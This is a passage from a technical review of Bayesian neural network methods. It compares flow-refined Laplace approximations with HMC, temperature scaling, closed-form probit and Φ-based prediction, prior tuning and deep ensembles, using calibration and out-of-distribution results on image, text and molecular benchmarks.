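| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST (digits) | 77.9 | 79.6 | 79.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 79.4 |

The increase on EMNIST is well outside the reported uncertainty of 0.6 or 0.7 points. The changes on MNIST and KMNIST are less certain but in the same direction. HMC itself detected unfamiliar images less well than the cruder approximation did, and the flow reproduced HMC's behaviour quite closely, so the increases aren't a failure of the flow.

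D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that we shouldn't expect exact inference to be good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs in general. They imagine a model that allows only two functions, which disagree everywhere. Once the data rule out one function, the posterior puts all its probability on the other, so no disagreement remains even on inputs far from the data. They also studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible in regression. With common designs, the uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training data, and HMC on networks of ordinary width gave results consistent with this.

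Last-layer methods are also limited by the features they receive. If a handwritten letter produces nearly the same features as a shirt, every plausible last layer will classify it as a shirt. A variational approximation over all the layers did better than HMC on all three Fashion-MNIST tests. For example, it accepted 71.3% of the KMNIST characters. But on CIFAR-10 it was far worse than any last-layer method, with an average FPR95 of 62.9%, so making every layer uncertain does not reliably solve the problem.

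### Text, and a small network with every layer uncertain

Kristiadi and colleagues also refined the last layer of a recurrent network on three text datasets: newsgroup posts (20NG), sentences from film reviews (SST) and questions (TREC). They refined all the weights of a small Fashion-MNIST network with 50 hidden units. The flow had length 5 for the text datasets and length 30 for the small network's result in the row below.

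| Task | Laplace NLL | Refined NLL | HMC NLL | MMD before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20NG | 1.2772 | 0.9904 | 0.9838 | 0.808, 0.643 |
| SST | 1.2570 | 1.0464 | 1.0787 | 0.474, 0.126 |
| TREC | 1.4206 | 1.3375 | 1.1545 | 0.708, 0.554 |
| Small network, all layers | 0.3597 | 0.3432 | 0.2908 | 0.278, 0.183 |

Refinement helped on every text dataset, and more than it did on the image datasets. On 20NG, it closed 98% of the NLL gap to HMC but reduced the MMD by only a fifth. On TREC, it reduced the MMD by about the same share but closed only 31% of the NLL gap. On SST, the refined posterior predicted better than HMC, but the text results have no error bars, so that difference may be noise.

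In the small network, where refinement removed less than half of the difference in NLL between Laplace and HMC, HMC classified 89.7% of the images correctly, compared with 88.0% for Laplace and 87.8% after refinement. This is the only experiment in which HMC was clearly more accurate than Laplace, and refinement did not improve accuracy. ECE is misleading here because refinement cut it from 7.7% to 4.6%, almost the same as HMC's 4.5%.

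MMD is also a doubtful measure of posterior accuracy when every layer is uncertain. Fifty hidden units can be ordered in about $3 \times 10^{64}$ ways without changing the network's predictions, so two equally good approximations could be centered on different copies of the same peak and have a large MMD between them. The HMC reference is also less reliable here. Its convergence statistic was 1.096, just under the usual limit of 1.1, whereas the last-layer image runs were all within 0.003 of the ideal value of 1.

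### Is the posterior the right target?

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argued that the goal is to estimate the predictive distribution accurately, "rather than find a generally accurate representation of the posterior". A Bayesian prediction averages the outputs of functions, so a second weight setting adds almost nothing if it computes nearly the same function as the first. It may add a lot if it comes from a different basin (a separate region of low training loss), because it may then compute a quite different function. On this view, a handful of separately trained networks can approximate the exact Bayesian prediction better than any number of samples from one basin.

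Their evidence included a regression problem small enough for them to run 200 HMC chains. Fifty separately trained networks came closer to HMC's predictions than a variational Gaussian did, and drawing more samples from the Gaussian hardly reduced its error.

Kristiadi and colleagues quoted this argument and said their own conclusion "differs slightly". They argued that an accurate non-Gaussian posterior can be worth pursuing even around a single peak. Their results support that much, because refining the posterior around one peak lowered the NLL on every dataset they tried.

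But the results fit Wilson and Izmailov's position at least as well. They asked for accuracy only in the regions of weight space that contribute most to the average, and the CIFAR-10 flow of length 5 seems to have roughly achieved that. The last-layer results cannot test their claim about separate basins, because the posterior there has only one peak. The results for the small all-layer network don't settle it either, since HMC's advantage there could come from visiting several peaks or from describing one of them better. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2025) found in *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks* that samplers which stay in one area are not inherently at a disadvantage, which gives some reason for caution about the first explanation.

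Later work on Laplace approximations has mostly focused on predictions. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) points out that all linearized Laplace methods share the same MAP centre, so their predictions differ only in covariance. It chooses a subspace of the weights based on how well the subspace preserves that covariance. The best subspace can need less than 1% of the parameters, but it is usually infeasible to compute. Jordahn and colleagues found that adding a distribution around each member of a large deep ensemble generally worsened predictions on familiar data, including when the distributions were refined with flows.

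### Updating on new data

Kristiadi and colleagues scored fixed posteriors on fixed test sets. A posterior also determines how predictions should change as data arrive, and exact Bayesian inference imposes a strict condition on this. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a photograph shows a cat, and is about to receive labels for ten other photographs. Take every possible set of labels, update the model on each, and average the new predictions using the probabilities that the model currently gives to those labels. The average must again be 70%:

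$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}, z)\right]$$

Here $z$ stands for the new labels. A model that satisfies this condition is called coherent. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, tested common approximations, including Laplace and variational inference, on synthetic regression and image classification. The approximations violated coherence, updated inconsistently, and forgot old data when new data came in sequence. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) shows theoretically that exact Bayesian updates do not forget under its assumptions, but this guarantee does not extend to Laplace or variational approximations.

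In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) approximated Gaussian processes, which allow exact inference, at increasing resolution and found that violations of coherence shrink as inference becomes more accurate. A Laplace approximation with a full covariance was nearly coherent on tabular data, a more favourable result than Pituk and colleagues had reported. TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables, was generally more accurate than that approximation but at least ten times less coherent on every classification dataset.

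Coherence matters when a model is used to choose its own training data. Reason and colleagues applied two formulas for the value of a new batch of labels to eight approximate models. The formulas agree under exact inference, but here they led to different choices of batch in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. The harm from a disagreement depended on how accurately the model predicted and was unrelated to how incoherent it was.

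## Can simpler methods give the same improvement?

Simpler methods can often give the same improvement. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, fitting a single number after training improved the NLL at least as much as refinement did. Replacing sampling with a formula can also recover much of the gain without a flow. Refinement helps less when the Laplace approximation already has a well-chosen prior, and training a second ordinary network helps more than refining the first.

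### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides a trained network's raw outputs $f_k$ by a positive number $T$ before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(f_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. For example, raw outputs of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and $T = 2$ changes these to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. A practitioner picks the $T$ with the lowest NLL on held-out data.

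In the experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues, temperature scaling had about the same NLL on Fashion-MNIST (0.2694) as refinement and HMC (both 0.2699). On CIFAR-10, its NLL of 0.1545 was lower than theirs (both 0.158). On CIFAR-100, refinement had a lower NLL than temperature scaling (0.9073 against 0.9155), and HMC's was lower still. Refinement also had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 (4.3% against 6.0%) and CIFAR-100 (4.5% against 8.9%).

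The CIFAR-100 comparison is flawed, however. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, yet the reported accuracy is 76.5% for the MAP network and 75.9% for its temperature-scaled version. The two figures probably come from different networks or different test images, which could explain an NLL gap of only 0.008.

Dividing the outputs by the temperature $T$ has the same effect as dividing the last layer's weights and biases by $T$. If the fitted $T$ was above 1, as it would be for an overconfident network, this shrank the weights towards zero. HMC's tighter prior on Fashion-MNIST also pulled these weights towards zero, so the two methods may have improved predictions there in much the same way.

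Kristiadi and colleagues could reply that temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every input, while a distribution over weights can lower confidence more on images where plausible weights disagree. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of inputs by confidence, so it cannot improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs. With more classes the ranking can change, but not in response to disagreement between weights. Responding to that disagreement is in principle an advantage of Bayesian methods, although refinement made detection worse on Fashion-MNIST.

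### Predicting without samples

Closed-form methods keep the Gaussian posterior and replace Monte Carlo integration with a formula. The first step is to find the distribution of the network's raw outputs. Linearisation does this by treating the network as a linear function of its weights near the MAP setting:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}}(x) + J(x)\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}})$$

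Here $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A linear function of Gaussian weights is Gaussian, so the outputs are Gaussian with mean $f_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}}(x)$ and covariance $J(x) H^{-1} J(x)^\top$.

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, argued that some Laplace approximations need to make predictions with the linearised network. Practitioners often replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which needs only first derivatives. That matrix is the exact Hessian of the linearised network, so the resulting Gaussian describes that network's weights. Predicting with the linearised network resolved common underfitting problems of the Laplace approximation.

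Kristiadi and colleagues objected that $J(x)$ takes a lot of computation and memory for every test input. They also showed that linearising the network and drawing 10,000 samples gave different uncertainties on a toy regression with an exact Hessian over all the layers. Neither objection applies to their main experiments, where only the last layer is uncertain, because the outputs are then already linear in the uncertain weights and $J(x)$ is just the features.

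The second step turns Gaussian outputs into probabilities. For two classes, with an output of mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the probit approximation is

$$\int \sigma(f)\,\mathcal{N}(f \mid m, s^2)\,df \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. It works because the logistic function closely resembles a rescaled normal cumulative distribution function, for which the integral has an exact solution. With $m = 2$ and $s = 1$, the formula gives 0.845, which is within 0.001 of the true average. Ignoring the uncertainty would give 0.881.

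The multi-class version divides each class's mean output by its own $\sqrt{1 + \pi s_k^2/8}$ before applying the softmax, so it acts like a temperature that varies with the input and the class. On the unrefined Laplace posterior for Fashion-MNIST, it cut the ECE from 10.5% to 3.3% and the NLL from 0.311 to 0.281, almost three quarters of the way to HMC's 0.270. On CIFAR-10, the ECE fell from 4.9% to 3.8%, but the NLL stayed at 0.161.

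Kristiadi and colleagues warned that two errors may be cancelling out. The formula ignores correlations between the outputs, which they said makes it overconfident, while Laplace approximations of large networks are often underconfident. But the formula can be either overconfident or underconfident, depending on the correlations. Suppose two classes have mean outputs of 2 and 0, each with variance 4. The formula gives the first class a probability of 0.78. If the outputs always rise and fall together, their difference is always 2 and the correct probability is 0.88, so the formula is underconfident. If the outputs are independent, the correct probability is about 0.73, so the formula is overconfident.

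Jordahn and colleagues found that the formula works well only when the prior is tuned for it. For unrefined Laplace approximations on CIFAR-10, tuning the prior precision for sampling gave an NLL of 0.208 with sampling and 0.358 with the formula. Tuning it for the formula lowered the formula's NLL to 0.201, nearly as good as the 0.199 they obtained with refinement.

Philipp Hennig, a co-author of the 2022 paper, later helped develop a more accurate alternative. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, changed the network's final step so that it suits Gaussian outputs. They kept the softmax's division by the sum but replaced its exponential with either the logistic function or the normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$. With $\Phi$, the average for each class is exact, and the prediction becomes

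$$p_k \approx \frac{\Phi\!\left(m_k/\sqrt{1 + s_k^2}\right)}{\sum_j \Phi\!\left(m_j/\sqrt{1 + s_j^2}\right)}$$

For mean outputs of 1, −1 and −2, each with variance 1, the three values of $\Phi$ are 0.760, 0.240 and 0.079, and dividing by their sum gives 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The only approximation is averaging the numerator and denominator separately, which is exact if the sum is the same for every sample. Mucsányi and colleagues trained the network with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class. This pushes the correct class's value towards 1 and the others towards 0, so the sum should stay close to 1.

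On ImageNet, the $\Phi$ formula had an average KL divergence of 0.0057 from a 10,000-sample prediction, compared with 0.0330 for the multi-class probit formula on a softmax network. When combined with a Laplace approximation on a small Vision Transformer, both new functions improved the NLL from 0.820 to about 0.795. On CIFAR-100, $\Phi$ improved it from 0.922 to 0.888, but the logistic function worsened it to 0.942.

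Some of the gain comes from the training loss. A ResNet-50 without any Bayesian step had an NLL of 0.915 with the logistic function and 0.937 with the softmax. The new functions also require further training, whereas refinement works on a finished softmax network. They save little time over sampling, because drawing ten samples added less than 6% to the ResNet-50's prediction time for a single image and less than 1.5% for batches of 16 or more. Mucsányi and colleagues compared their formulas with sampling from Gaussians, so it is unclear how the formulas would perform against a refined posterior.

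Avoiding sampling saves more computation when the weights in earlier layers are uncertain too. In *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024) predict in a single pass by linearising each activation function locally and using Gaussian approximations at the linear layers. They applied this method to transformers, including GPT-2.

### Tuning the prior

The unrefined Laplace approximation was at a disadvantage in the 2022 experiments. Its prior precision was chosen by maximizing the evidence, the recommended practice at the time, while refinement used the value tuned for HMC. Using HMC's prior and 10,000 samples instead of 20 lowered the Laplace approximation's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 9.8% to 4.9%. The extra samples may have helped a little, but most of the improvement probably came from the prior. On Fashion-MNIST, the same changes had almost no effect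 on ECE.

Jordahn and colleagues made the comparison fairer by tuning the prior precision separately for each method on held-out data. They trained 30 networks for each task and used 200 samples per prediction. The table shows the average NLL of a single network, and the refined posterior uses a flow of length 10.

| Task | Network | Plain | Laplace | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-16-4 | 0.222 | 0.208 | 0.199 |
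| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 0.215 | 0.187 | 0.190 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-16-4 | 1.022 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | Small BERT | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0.406 |
| QM9 (energy of molecules) | PaiNN | −3.091 | −3.126 | −3.159 |

The QM9 values are negative because the network predicts a probability density, which can exceed 1. Refinement clearly improved the NLL of the smaller CIFAR-10 network, slightly worsened that of the larger one, and made no meaningful difference on CIFAR-100. On QM9 it also reduced the average error of the predicted energies by 4% compared with the Laplace approximation. Refinement lowered the ECE on all five tasks, for example from 2.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100.

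These WideResNets did not use the usual batch normalization, but Jordahn and colleagues repeated the CIFAR tests with it. On CIFAR-10, a length-5 flow improved the NLL from 0.174 to 0.169, about half the gain reported in 2022. On CIFAR-100, the NLL was 0.885 for the tuned Laplace approximation and 0.886 for the refined posterior, whereas in 2022 refinement had improved it by 0.079.

Tuning probably explains part of the 2022 gain, though neither study isolated its effect. The CIFAR-100 comparison is especially hard to interpret because Kristiadi and colleagues used only the diagonal of the Hessian there, while Jordahn and colleagues used the full Hessian, which probably also improved the unrefined approximation.

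Laplace baselines can be very poor in other studies too. In *Walking on the Fiber*, Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025) reported an NLL of 2.42 for a Laplace baseline on handwritten digits, worse than the 2.30 from giving all ten digits equal probability. They note that such baselines are sensitive to the network's size and the quality of the MAP weights.

### Deep ensembles

In the experiments by Jordahn and colleagues, a deep ensemble of two plain networks had a better NLL than one refined network on all five tasks. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, the ensemble's NLL was 0.175 and the refined network's was 0.199. The ensemble was also more accurate (94.7% against 93.8%), while refinement left accuracy unchanged.

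Jordahn and colleagues also refined every member of an ensemble. The table shows the NLL for WRN-16-4 networks.

| Dataset | Members | Plain | Laplace | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.175 | 0.171 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.151 | 0.154 | 0.155 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.139 | 0.146 | 0.148 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.755 | 0.779 | 0.805 |

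With 20 ensemble members, refinement made no difference on SST-2 but still helped on QM9 (−3.390 against −3.356). Ensembles with a distribution around each member generally remained slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Underconfidence is one likely cause of the worse NLL in large ensembles. Averaging predictions usually raises accuracy, but it can't make an ensemble more confident than its members are on average. On CIFAR-100, a single refined network was 73.5% accurate with an ECE of 1.3%, so its average confidence was at most about 75%. An ensemble of 20 such networks was 79.1% accurate, so it was underconfident by at least four percentage points. Its ECE was 10.3%, compared with 4.9% for an ensemble of 20 plain networks. The plain networks were individually much worse calibrated, so there was more overconfidence for averaging to correct.

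When Jordahn and colleagues shrank the Gaussians around the members of Laplace ensembles, the NLL improved. They suggest that tuning the members jointly might therefore work better than tuning each one alone. They say performance may also suffer because the approximations are too crude, ignore uncertainty in the earlier layers, use poorly chosen priors, or treat weight settings differently even when those settings compute the same function. Too few samples cannot be the reason, because performance had levelled off by 200 samples.

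Kristiadi and colleagues cited the success of deep ensembles as evidence that a better approximation of the posterior matters more than extra samples. But adding a reasonable distribution around each peak usually didn't help large ensembles, which suggests that better coverage of the posterior doesn't fully explain their success.

The stronger reply is that refinement can take less time and memory than an ensemble. An ensemble of $K$ networks multiplies training time, memory and prediction time by $K$. With a refined last layer, the rest of the network runs only once, and memory use depends on what the user stores. For ten classes, the full covariance matrix has more than twice as many entries as a WRN-16-4 has weights (about 2.7 million). Storing 200 refined settings instead takes about 512,000 numbers, roughly a fifth of what a second network would need. Jordahn and colleagues recommend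 last-layer methods when memory is tight, and plain ensembles otherwise.

Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *Last Layer Empirical Bayes*, tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from one network by using a flow as the prior. They observe that an ensemble behaves like a Bayesian network whose prior was learned from the data. If the prior is free to match the approximate posterior, the KL divergence between them vanishes from the ELBO, and training only has to maximize the average log-likelihood of the data. This objective alone could shrink the distribution to a single point, so they rely on the flow's invertibility to keep some spread.

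The method performed about as well as others that use similar amounts of compute, and worse than ensembles. On CIFAR-10 it had an accuracy of 92.9% and an ECE of 6%, compared with 94.8% and 1% for an ensemble of five plain networks. The last-layer Laplace baseline was 92.8% accurate but had an ECE of 70%, so its average confidence was only about 23%. A single plain network, with an ECE of 5%, is a more useful comparison, and the learned prior did not improve on it.
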